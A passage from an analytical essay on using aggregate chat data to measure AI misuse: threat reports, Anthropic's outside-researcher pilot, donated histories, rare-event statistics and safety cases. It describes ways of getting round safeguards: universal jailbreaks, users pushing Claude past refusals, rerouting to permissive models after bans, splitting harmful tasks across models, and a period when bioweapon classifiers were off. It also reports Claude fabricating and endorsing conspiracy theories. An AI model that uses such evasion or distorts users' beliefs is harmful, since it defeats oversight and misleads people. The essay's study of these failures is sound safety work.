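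Threat reports can also make influence operations look less successful than they are. Most of the influence content Anthropic found attracted little or no genuine attention, but the company stopped several operations before they could build an audience. Operations it didn't catch had more time to grow. Reach also varies widely among published cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation in August that seems to have reached only small audiences. Two months later, OpenAI rated the Russian operation in Latin America Category Five, the highest rating of any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

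A provider's own interests may also influence which cases it publishes. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers campaigns, probably from China, that criticised AI data centres and were linked to false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaigns had spread meaningfully beyond their own activity, but considered them significant because the operators were testing arguments against AI infrastructure. That may be a sound reason to publish, but a company is also likely to be especially alert to attacks on its own business.

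Press coverage can generalize from such cases. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, concludes from the September cases that a handful of people can now run operations that once needed "legions of spies, engineers or hackers". The cases support that claim for some operators, but do not show how many people have tried the same and failed, or how many would get similar results.

A provider could measure the rate of misuse by applying a fixed definition to a random sample of accounts and having people review the results. This method would still miss well-hidden operations, and measuring a very rare kind of misuse would require an enormous sample. But if the provider repeated the same procedure each year, readers would at least not mistake changes in publishing policy for changes in behaviour.

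### Warning and deterrence

Defenders of threat reports can reply that the reports are meant to warn people, not to estimate how common misuse is. A bank that learns about a new kind of fraud can look for it without knowing what share of chatbot users commit it. Unusual cases are especially useful as warnings because security teams are less likely to know about them already.

There is good evidence that the warnings help other providers. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) that Anthropic's published work allowed it to connect an influence operation on Claude to someone it had banned from ChatGPT the year before. Anthropic's Kenyan case, in turn, began with a tip from OpenAI. Providers can exchange such tips privately, but published reports also reach journalists, small companies and researchers with whom they have no sharing arrangement.

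The evidence for deterrence is weaker. The platform that served virologists regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's bans, and its developer changed the software to send sensitive requests to more permissive models. OpenAI's June 2025 report, also called *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, has a section on renewed activity by the influence operation STORM-2035. In Mali, the finished surveillance system ran on local models, so banning its developer did not shut it down.

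These cases mostly show the effect of bans, not of publication. Exposure may threaten an advertising agency more than it does a state security service, since a named agency might lose clients even if it can open new accounts. Deterrence is also easier to see when it fails, because people who return after a ban may appear in a later report, while those who read about a case and decide not to try leave no conversations for a provider to find.

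## Letting outside researchers ask the questions

Providers decide which questions to ask of their usage data and which answers to publish, much as they decide which misuse cases to describe. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports AI researchers' complaint that companies release only the data they want others to see. Anka Reuel, a doctoral student at Stanford, objects that no independent source can corroborate that data. A usage study can report only correct figures and still leave out the question most likely to embarrass the company. The policy researcher Gabriel Nicholas had already called for researcher access in 2024.

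Anthropic acknowledges that providers often analyze usage to answer their own questions, and that public datasets lean towards casual use. In 2026 it ran a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of Claude conversations and Anthropic ran them through Clio. The company believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

### From proposal to publication

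The groups were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The partnerships began in February 2026. Each group's agreement limited Anthropic's review to four matters: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Each study then went through the same steps:

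1. **Proposal.** The group submitted its research questions and the facets it wanted Clio to extract. Anthropic's staff helped with the wording and assessed legal risk. According to Anthropic, they did not steer the design towards flattering results.
2. **Trial.** Anthropic ran the facets on WildChat, and the group revised them.
3. **Legal and privacy review.** Anthropic's legal and privacy teams checked the final design against the standards for its own research.
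4. **Full run.** Anthropic ran the study, at its own expense, on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, and METR studied Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.
5. **Review of the results.** Anthropic staff read every open-ended cluster before sharing the results.
6. **Analysis.** The group had about 60 days to write up its findings. Anthropic then asked for some corrections to descriptions of how Clio works.
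7. **Release.** Anthropic published the same aggregates that the groups had received. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* puts the release at 2,077 rows.

Outsiders can use the released data to check a group's arithmetic or look for patterns it missed, but not to check Claude's labels.

### What Anthropic held back

| Study | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
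|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude the facet that Anthropic removed entirely. In Stanford's results, the affected clusters were on average more than twice as large as the rest.

Anthropic says it shared most clusters that described misuse and withheld those that explained how users got around its safeguards. It gave the researchers a brief reason for each one it withheld. Shao and colleagues, the Stanford group, instead write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations, which had not complied with its usage policies. The remaining data do contain misuse, although that wording could suggest otherwise. One cluster the group published describes users who invoked urgency, emotion or authority to push Claude past a refusal.

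Removals on this scale hardly affect findings about common behaviour. Stanford found friction between the user and Claude in 49.7% of conversations. If Anthropic removed 5% of the original sample, the share in the full sample was between 47.2% and 52.2%, whatever the removed conversations contained. But a behaviour that occurred in 1% of conversations could have disappeared from the results.

### What the three groups found

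When Anthropic announced the results on 26 August 2026, only Stanford had a full write-up available. Oxford and METR had preliminary findings, and neither appears to have published a full account since.

Shao and colleagues asked how much control people keep when they work with Claude. On a five-level scale from the AI acting alone to complete human control, 72% of conversations were at the fourth level, where the person leads and the AI assists. In another 18%, Claude worked with little or no human input. That share was 59% for making presentations and 5% for personal medical guidance. The sample excludes Claude Code and Cowork, where Claude works more independently, so these figures probably overstate how much control people keep across all of Anthropic's products.

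People put more effort into tasks with higher stakes. Conversations averaged 6.5 turns for trivial tasks and 12.4 for high-stakes ones, such as regulatory filings. The share of users who took Claude's output unchanged fell from 21% to 13%. But users also reworked the output less often in high-stakes tasks (52%) than in tasks one tier below (60%), and more often asked Claude to explain it. Shao and colleagues interpret this as closer scrutiny in their results section and as a possible weakening of human oversight in their conclusion. The transcripts don't show which is right, because someone who asks for an explanation may then check it with a lawyer or simply accept it.

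Claude was at least partly responsible for about 81% of the conversations with friction. In 42%, an unclear request led Claude to misunderstand, and the problems compounded. In another 39%, the friction began with Claude, and in the remaining 19%, it began with the user. Claude's fabrications caused 8.3% of the friction, or about 4% of all conversations. Friction means something that slows the user down, so a fabrication that nobody noticed might not count.

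The study also found that Claude taught users at similar rates in all 19 countries it compared. Users in countries with higher scores for government AI readiness more often sought to understand Claude's answers (a correlation of 0.54). In countries with lower scores, more users applied the output directly. The p-values were 0.018 and 0.049, respectively. Because the researchers tested three relationships, a standard correction would require a p-value below about 0.017, so the pattern is only suggestive.

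The Oxford group is studying how people feel while using Claude. In its early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when it refused or disagreed. Patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment also resembled those in a separate study of everyday web browsing. It is unclear whether Claude's behaviour affects users' moods, since hostile users may be provoking the refusals. Claude also rated both the user and the assistant from the same text. A cheerful exchange could lead it to rate the user as happier and the assistant as warmer, so the ratings could be correlated even if the user's real mood had nothing to do with Claude's behaviour.

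METR is estimating how much time coding agents save. It compares the time a task took with Claude's estimate of how long it would have taken without AI. The sampling period included the release of a new Claude model, and early results suggest that newer models save considerably more time than older ones.

To test the guesses, METR compared them with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated. But guesses can be correlated with the true times and still be consistently too high or too low. Suppose a task takes two hours without AI and one hour with it. If Claude guesses that it would take four hours without AI, a twofold speed-up looks fourfold, and if Claude doubles the true time for every task, the correlation is still perfect. An error by a constant factor would cancel out in a comparison between two models if people gave both models similar tasks,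 but they may have saved harder tasks for the newer one.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) studies the question using public data. Claude Code can add a line to a code contribution that names the model used, so the researchers could compare the same developers with and without access to a higher-scoring model. They counted the contributions that developers finished and merged into a larger project, and found that better benchmark scores did not really lead to more of them. Both results could be true, since a developer who finishes sooner may use the time for something else. Others can collect the same records without Anthropic's permission, which is an advantage of the public study.

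### What remained under Anthropic's control

The pilot gave outsiders real control over the questions and conclusions. The agreements explicitly allow results that are inconvenient for Anthropic, and Stanford could publish its finding that Claude contributed to most of the friction. Anthropic's right to review accuracy is the vaguest of its four powers, and the company could use it to contest an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic says it requested corrections only to descriptions of its method.

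Anthropic chose groups that it already knew and trusted to cope with the problems of a pilot. That is a sensible way to start, but a group that hopes for another study has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. There is no sign that this influenced the findings. The risk of such influence would be smaller if an independent panel chose the next participants.

METR's proposal also overlapped with Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic put METR in touch with its economics team and says this improved both groups' work. The contact may well have prevented mistakes, but it also makes any agreement between their results weaker confirmation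 than if the two groups had worked separately.

Anthropic also drew the samples. As in 2024, it left out business customers, which is a serious gap in research on work. Outsiders could not confirm that the remaining conversations were a random sample.

Moreover, Claude labelled its own conversations. If it tends to blame vague requests for its own misunderstandings, Stanford's figures understate how often Claude was at fault. Anthropic could reduce this problem by having another company's model label the same sample inside Anthropic's systems and publishing both sets of labels.

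Closer access can come with heavier redaction. For a separate project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff examined non-public evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, so readers at least know how much they must take on trust.

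### Joint studies and surveys

OpenAI has brought in outside academics as co-authors. Harvard (2025) describes the ChatGPT study by Chatterji and colleagues as joint work between the Harvard economist David Deming and OpenAI's in-house economists. In a joint study, outside researchers can work with people who know the data well, and they can add other sources, such as the employment records in that study. But the company's employees share responsibility for the conclusions, whereas Anthropic's staff were not authors of the Stanford paper.

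Deming has also worked on a survey that can be used to check providers' figures. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers about their jobs and their use of AI. It found that measures based on chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that span many occupations. A request to tidy a paragraph could come from a nurse or an estate agent, and the log may not show which. The survey also covers people who don't use AI, so it can measure adoption rates, which a provider could not learn from its own conversations. In most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers had adopted AI.

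### Donated conversations

Users can also give their chat histories directly to researchers, bypassing the provider, as in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of health advice. A much larger project, Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, collected a year of ChatGPT conversations from 73,852 people in the United States who agreed to take part. Its published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults between July 2025 and June 2026.

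The Rutgers researchers have information about their panelists that transcripts rarely contain, which let them find, for example, that mothers asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers. They also studied how people respond to ChatGPT's answers about politics. Users requested evidence in only 0.22% of political conversations, though some may have checked the answers elsewhere without mentioning it.

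Independent researchers still have to choose definitions. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations in the Rutgers data, but the share rose to 22% when a separate classifier checked every conversation for health content and counted emotional support as health. Neither figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's estimate for health, which counts messages rather than conversations.

Donated histories can also show how one person's use changes over time. For *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), 36 students at one US university each uploaded their complete ChatGPT history for up to $20. Software anonymised the histories before the researchers read them. Anthropic's pilot did not support this kind of research, because each study drew a separate random sample of conversations. Thirty-six people are far too few to estimate how common a behaviour is, but they may be enough to show how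 a habit develops.

The main weakness of donation is that people choose whether to take part. Someone who has confided a crime or an affair to a chatbot is less likely to hand over the record, so donated data probably underrepresent the most sensitive conversations, and a larger panel does not fix this. Donors also cannot consent on behalf of the friends, patients or partners they have written about.

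A larger dataset does help with rare events. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, the Rutgers data should contain about 34 cases, assuming donors are typical in this respect. A pilot sample of 250,000 should contain two or three, too few for Clio to show as a cluster.

Reuel and Shayne Longpre, who recently completed a doctorate at MIT, lead the AI Observatory. According to Guo, it combines 24,521 conversations from seven existing datasets, all shared with users' consent. The conversations involve 52 models from several companies, so researchers can compare models across companies, which they couldn't do with one provider's records. But the collection averages only about 470 conversations per model, spread over 2023 to 2025, and an apparent difference between two models may come from differences between the people who used them.

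### Access by law

None of these routes gives outsiders a right to a provider's own records. The EU's Digital Services Act creates such a right to data held by very large online platforms and search engines. Researchers who want to study systemic risks apply to a national regulator, which decides whether they qualify and, if they do, sends the company a request for the data. The company can ask for changes if the request would expose trade secrets or seriously weaken security, but the regulator decides whether to make them.

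Under a similar system for AI conversations, the provider would no longer choose the researchers. The Act covers a chatbot only if the European Commission designates it as one of these very large services. Even with legal access, checking labels would still conflict with protecting privacy, because someone outside the company would have to read some of the conversations.

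## From a sample of conversations to a whole population

Most usage studies measure how often something happens in a sample of conversations. Regulators and the public often want to know how much harm a model causes in total, including to people who never use it. Estimating that total from a sample requires assumptions about conversations outside the sample and about events that don't appear in any conversation.

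### The factors in a total

For one kind of behaviour over a given period, the total harm is

$$H = N \times \pi \times h \times v$$

Here $N$ is the number of conversations, $\pi$ is the share that show the behaviour, $h$ is the chance that such a conversation leads to harm, and $v$ is the average severity of the harm when it occurs.

A provider can count its own traffic almost exactly. According to Chatterji and colleagues, people sent 451 million messages a day to ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day a year later. With that much growth, the number of bad answers would have nearly tripled even if the rate of bad answers had halved. Work-related messages fell from 47% of the total to 27% over the same year, even though their number rose from 213 million a day to 716 million.

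Classifiers can estimate $\pi$ once an analyst corrects for their errors, but the records contain little about $h$ or $v$. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential to distort the user's beliefs in 0.076% of conversations. If people have 100 million conversations a day with AI assistants, about 76,000 of them have that potential. The number that lead to harm would be 7,600 a day at a rate of one in ten and 76 at one in 1,000, and the transcripts give little basis for choosing between these figures.

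Measuring $\pi$ more precisely hardly improves the estimate of the total while $h$ is this uncertain. If an analyst knows $\pi$ to within a factor of two and $h$ to within a factor of 100, the highest plausible total is 200 times the lowest. A perfect classifier would only reduce that ratio to 100.

Average severity is hard to estimate from a sample because a few extreme cases can dominate it. If 999 people lose an afternoon to bad advice and one person dies, that death accounts for nearly all the harm, and a sample will probably miss it.

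Published totals often stop after the first two factors. One example is the Australian Psychological Society's figure of 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This figure helps estimate how many people need a good response, but not how many people ChatGPT harmed. Emotional distress exists in every society, as OpenAI points out, and the conversation may have helped some of these users.

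### Patterns too rare to form a cluster

The aggregation threshold limits how rare a pattern can be and still appear in the results of a research run. For example, if each cluster must contain at least 50 conversations, a pattern must occur in about 1 in 5,000 conversations to appear in a sample of 250,000, the size used in Anthropic's pilot. A pattern that occurs in nearly 20,000 of 100 million conversations could therefore stay hidden.

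The limit is approximate because the number of cases in a sample varies by chance. A pattern with a prevalence of exactly 1 in 5,000 would reach the minimum only about half the time. That chance rises from about 5% for a pattern with 15,600 cases in 100 million to about 95% for one with 25,000.

| Conversations sampled | Minimum cluster size | Prevalence needed | Cases in 100 million at that prevalence |
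|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 250,000 | 500 | 1 in 500 | 200,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 1 in 2,000 | 50,000 |

The real limits are probably higher, because the table assumes that all the cases form their own cluster. If k-means splits them evenly between two clusters, the pattern must be twice as common to appear. Cases can also disappear into a larger, harmless cluster. If the facet covers only the topic, conversations with dangerous advice on drug doses will probably end up in the same cluster as ordinary questions about drug doses. Fifty conversations from a handful of people would not appear either, because the minimum also applies to accounts.

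### What it means to find no cases

An analyst who knows what to look for can set a much tighter limit with a classifier. Suppose it finds no cases in $n$ conversations chosen at random. The highest prevalence that would still leave a 5% chance of this result satisfies

$$(1 - \pi)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \pi \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 250,000 conversations, the 95% upper bound is 1.2 in 100,000, or 1,200 cases in 100 million.

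This calculation assumes that the classifier catches every case. If it catches only half, the bound doubles to 2,400, and if it catches 1%, the bound rises to 120,000. In general, the upper bound on the rate is $3/(n \times Se)$, where $Se$ is the classifier's sensitivity. Finding no cases is therefore weak evidence that a behaviour is rare unless someone has measured how well the classifier detects it.

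Lowering the bound to 10 cases in 100 million would require checking 30 million conversations and finding no cases, even with a classifier that misses nothing. At the 2024 price of extracting one Clio facet, this would cost about $13,500, which a large provider could easily afford. But if the classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000, people would have to read 3,000 conversations to establish that none was a real case, which would somewhat reduce users' privacy.

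The bound also applies only to the period and traffic that the analyst sampled. A clean result from April and May is weak evidence about June if the provider releases a new model on June 1.

### Conversations outside the sample

Published studies usually cover consumer accounts, and they exclude different groups:

| Study | Included | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, published results | Claude.ai Free and Pro | Team, Enterprise, API and zero-retention customers |
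| Anthropic's 2026 pilot | Free, Pro and Max plans | Team, Enterprise and API customers; Claude Code users who had not agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models |
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Business, Enterprise and Education plans; people who opted out of training; self-reported under-18s; logged-out users; deleted conversations; banned accounts |

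Some studies include business traffic, such as Google's study of Gemini and parts of the Anthropic Economic Index. A rate measured on consumer traffic is a poor guide to business traffic, because API customers hand tasks over to Claude more often than consumers do, which may make people less likely to notice a mistake before it has consequences.

Missing traffic can leave the overall share of a behaviour very uncertain. Suppose a study covers 60% of a provider's conversations and finds a behaviour in 0.1% of them. Without any assumption about the other 40%, the overall share could be anywhere from 0.06%, if none of those conversations show the behaviour, to 40.06%, if all of them do. The upper figure is implausible, but ruling it out requires evidence from outside the study.

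Zero-retention traffic may leave no conversations to sample later. Even when the provider stores conversations, the deployer may hold more important information. If a bank uses a model to summarise loan applications, the provider may have the summaries, but only the bank knows who was refused a loan.

No provider has records of what people ask its competitors' models. Downloaded open-weight models leave a larger gap, because people can run them on their own computers without sending the conversation to anyone. Adding up every provider's figures would therefore miss some use. It would also count people twice if they used two services, and the total would make sense only if all the providers used the same definitions.

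### Bans that move misuse elsewhere

When a provider bans an abusive account, the misuse disappears from the provider's records whether or not the user stops. Suppose 1,000 people use a model for fraud. The provider bans 400 of them, of whom 300 switch to other models and 100 stop. The number of fraudsters falls by 40% in the provider's data but by only 10% across all models.

The ban may still have reduced harm by more than 10%. If the 300 can do only half as much damage with the models they switch to, total harm falls by 25%. The benefit depends on how good the alternatives are, which the provider cannot learn from its records. The virology platform's switch to more permissive models shows that displacement happens, but a few published cases are not enough to tell how often.

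Excluding banned accounts from a study has a similar effect. If 2,000 of a million conversations are abusive, the true rate is 0.2%. If the provider bans the accounts behind 1,500 of them before it draws the sample, the measured rate will be about 0.05%. Faster enforcement would lower the published rate even if people attempted as much misuse as before.

One company's enforcement can also distort the trend another company measures. The 300 people who switched models would appear in a competitor's records as a rise in fraud, even though nobody new had started committing it.

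### What happens outside the conversation

Even a complete set of transcripts would leave out most consequences of the conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that some users had adopted conspiracy theories that Claude endorsed and had acted on them. A transcript contains such an outcome only if the user comes back and mentions it. People who have lost trust in the model, or who have become too unwell to write, may never do so.

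Outcomes for people other than the user are even less likely to appear. In some conversations, Claude called someone "toxic" or "narcissistic" based on the user's description and told the user what to do about the relationship. That person might lose a partner or a friend because of a judgement they never saw, and a count of affected users would not include them.

Estimating the harm a model causes also requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about stopping a prescribed drug, and 100 of them then stop. If 60 would have stopped anyway, the chatbot led another 40 to stop. If 150 would have stopped without it, the chatbot persuaded 50 to continue. The conversations could look much the same in both cases.

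Researchers sometimes fill this gap with an estimate. In Anthropic's pilot, for example, METR used Claude's guesses about coding time. A similar guess about a person's health or marriage would be much harder to check.

### What surveys and a trial added

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) combined usage records with surveys and a randomised trial. The study, by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, shows how much other kinds of data can change the interpretation of usage records.

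Researchers built 25 classifiers for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. In a preliminary set of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations from late 2024, most classifiers flagged voice conversations 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. Someone with only these records might conclude that speaking to ChatGPT makes people more emotional.

For the trial, the researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They also assigned personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. They found no clear evidence that conversations contained more emotional cues when people were assigned to voice, and the model's own messages contained these cues more often in text. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional engagement tend to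 choose voice. If so, removing the voice feature might do little to reduce emotional use.

The trial does not rule out an effect of voice. Participants may have behaved less naturally with a voice and topics they had not chosen, and those in the voice groups could still type. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, so the results could be biased if different kinds of people dropped out of different groups.

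The surveys helped check the classifiers. The researchers linked 4,076 responses to users' accounts, though only about 400 of these users had enough English conversations to compare. Those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend had emotional cues in more of their conversations. This is evidence that the labels reflect something users recognise in themselves, which nobody could establish from transcripts alone. But the respondents may not be representative, because they chose to answer a pop-up on the website, and the voice mode under study was at first available only on phones.

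The trial also measured outcomes that chat records lack. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial can compare versions of ChatGPT, but it cannot show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse for people than not using it.

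Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, socialised less and were more dependent on it. They chose how long to use it beyond the daily minimum, so this does not show that heavy use caused the problems. Those who socialised less at the start also tended to use it more, although that correlation was weak (−0.09).

At equal usage time, people in the voice groups were less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people in the text group. But voice users spent more time, averaging 5.56 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one, compared with 4.35 for text. If voice caused the extra use, holding time equal removes part of voice's effect. The result therefore does not show what would happen if a provider gave everyone a voice feature.

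A trial with 981 participants is also too small to study rare harms. If none of them had suffered a particular harm, the true rate could still be about 0.3% by the rule of three, or 2.4 million people among 800 million users. Usage records are much better for finding small groups. Among about 6,000 heavy users of voice, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues warn that an average over the whole platform could hide effects on such users.

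Linking records to people reduces their privacy. The researchers had to connect conversations to account identifiers to follow users over time, although they stored only the classifiers' labels. Anthropic tells participants in its interview studies that it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. The company says it would revisit its threat model for outside research if it supported studies that follow people over time.

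### Harm from many ordinary conversations

The formula for total harm assumes that each conversation has its own separate chance of causing harm. That works for a wrong drug dose, but not for harm that builds up over many conversations. Sharma and colleagues argue that small distortions can compound. Someone who acts on a slightly false belief may end up in a situation that reflects it, then bring that situation to the next conversation. A reviewer who read 200 such conversations one at a time could reasonably rate every one as harmless.

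Measuring this requires following the same people over time and comparing them with similar people who did not have the conversations. Without the comparison, it is hard to tell whether the conversations caused a change. Phang and colleagues found that a small group of heavy users showed more emotional cues over time, but could not tell whether the model or events in the users' lives were responsible.

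Small effects can also add up across people. Sharma and colleagues imagine someone who values a forest but is short of time, and asks an AI model to draft a public comment on a plan to clear it. The draft does not reflect their views. One such comment would hardly matter, but if 20,000 people submitted drafts that leaned the same way, officials could get a false picture of public opinion and approve a plan that most residents opposed.

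Aggregate analysis suits part of this problem. A classifier could compare what users said they wanted with what the drafts argued, and averaging the results over thousands of conversations could reveal a lean too slight to notice in any one of them. The analysis could not show how many people edited their drafts before sending them, or whether the comments changed the decision.

### Misuse split between accounts and models

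People can also deliberately divide a harmful project into harmless-looking parts. Clio found the network of spam accounts because the accounts all made similar requests. If ten accounts each asked for a different part of a project, their requests would probably go into ten different clusters. Investigators would need another link between the accounts, such as a shared payment method.

Misuse is harder to detect when the work is divided between models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that combining models can produce harmful results, including manipulative tweets and vulnerable code, at much higher rates than either model alone. In one approach, a weaker model turned a harmful task into benign ones for a stronger model to solve. The stronger model's provider would have records of only the benign requests, and might correctly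 report finding no violations.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio might miss misuse split across requests to different models. Two providers could detect it by comparing records, but they would first need a reason to suspect particular accounts. If one of the models is a weaker one running on the abuser's own computer, no second provider has records to compare.

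## Aggregate usage data as evidence in a safety case

Providers have to decide whether to release a model or keep it running without knowing how much total harm it does. They can justify the decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Companies in nuclear power and aviation also write safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of how AI researchers have borrowed the method, dates much of the interest in safety cases for advanced AI to 2024, when the UK's AI Security Institute put them on its research agenda.

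### Claims, arguments and defeat

A safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones that evidence can test, with an argument for why the broad claim follows if the smaller ones are true. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an invented AI assistant. Its top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk of a certain large-scale harm above a threshold. One supporting claim is that the harmful requests in the developer's tests resemble those that real users would make. Another is that the developer will correct the deployment within a month of finding that risk is rising towards the threshold.

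Usage data matter most in safety cases that depend on safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a simpler argument for weaker models, that they lack the ability to help with serious misuse. A developer can support this argument with tests before release. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, and safeguards can fail after release.

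New evidence defeats a claim if it shows that the claim is false. It can also remove the support for a claim that may still be true. If an inspector finds that a smoke alarm has no battery, its silence over the past year is no longer evidence that there was no fire, even if there wasn't one.

### A named misuse is rare

Suppose a provider claims that people get help with fraud in fewer than 10 of every million conversations. It runs a classifier on a million conversations chosen at random, and reviewers read everything the classifier flags. If they confirm 30 cases, the true rate is very likely above 20 per million and the claim is false. Any cases the classifier missed would only make the rate higher.

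If the reviewers confirm just two cases, the upper limit on the true rate depends heavily on how many cases were missed. With a sensitivity of 90%, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7 per million, which is consistent with the claim, but with a sensitivity of 20%, it could be as high as 31 per million.

Usage data are therefore better for refuting an assumption than for proving that something is absent, because a refutation needs only enough confirmed cases, while proof of absence requires knowledge of unflagged conversations and traffic outside the sample. Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio "cannot conclusively prove the absence of certain patterns or behaviors", because errors in its steps or deliberate evasion could hide them. Evasion is a particular problem for a safety case because a provider that measured its classifier's sensitivity on last year's fraudsters may overestimate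 how many it catches this year, after some have learned to avoid detection.

Enforcement counts are much weaker evidence than a measured rate. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026), a website about the company's safety practices, reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. Its July 2026 update reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many. As with counts of published cases, more users or better detection could explain the rise. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking other rules, such as limits on which countries it serves, and one person can open many accounts. The increase therefore neither supports nor defeats a claim that any particular misuse is rare.

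### Safeguards work in deployment as they did in testing

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes an argument of this kind. Anthropic concluded that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". For its more capable models, the main safeguard is a set of classifiers that block dangerous answers in real time. Anthropic reasoned that someone without expertise would need guidance over weeks or months, and would therefore need a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on many different questions.

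The evidence that such jailbreaks are rare came mainly from people who were looking for them. More than 100 hackers a month took part in a bug bounty programme that paid up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and contractors searched the dark web. Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. It had fixed nearly all those that hackers and outside testers reported privately, though more slowly than it had hoped.

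Monitoring of ordinary traffic played a small part. In 2025 Anthropic described a second set of classifiers that would check conversations afterwards, when they could use more time and computing power. By February it had "de-emphasized this measure" because the results were not "actionable enough to prioritize".

Six months later, Anthropic disclosed a gap that its February argument had overlooked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the blocking classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic, so the lack of flags from these platforms was not evidence that no misuse had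 occurred.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message sent on these platforms during the gap. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clear misuse. Because the screening covered every message, the remaining doubt is about what Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic could estimate that from the red-teaming transcripts, since many of those requests were written to be harmful. The share that Sonnet 5 flagged would give a rough estimate of its sensitivity, but would probably overstate it for people who disguise what they want.

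Anthropic nevertheless raised its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low, and wrote that the discovery made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. The gap weakened the argument, although it was not evidence that anyone was harmed.

Comparing the number of exchanges served with the number classified might have exposed the problem much earlier. Over eleven months, an average of about 12 million exchanges a month reached a model without passing through the classifiers, so the two counts would have differed by a large amount. Anthropic regularly tested whether the same prompts were blocked on its own service and on two cloud platforms, but these tests did not reveal the gap.

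Anthropic has since strengthened its testing with an automated red-teaming system. In an October 2026 update (Anthropic, 2026), it compared the system with its bug bounties on eight questions and three generations of its production classifiers. Such tests are good evidence of how hard a classifier is to get past, but they do not show whether it is switched on everywhere.

### No large unforeseen use has appeared

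Clustering is a good way to test this claim because one large, unexpected cluster would disprove it, once investigators had confirmed what the cluster contained. If "large" means 1% of conversations, or 2,500 in a sample of 250,000, finding no such cluster is moderately good evidence for the claim. Clustering could still miss a use of that size if the facet covers only the topic and what is new is how people work with the model.

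Some of Anthropic's claims depend on how its models are used. In its February assessment of sabotage by AI models, Anthropic judged serious harm very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed the models' work. It judged such harm "highly plausible" if models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight. It also said it knew less about how other organisations used its models than about its own use.

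Aggregate data could fill part of that gap. The Economic Index, for example, has measured how often business customers hand tasks over to Claude. If a safety case assumed that people reviewed most of a model's work, a shift towards unsupervised work could invalidate it even if the model stayed the same. But someone who hands over a task may still check the result, so the provider would also have to ask its customers whether they do.

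### Total harm stays below a stated level

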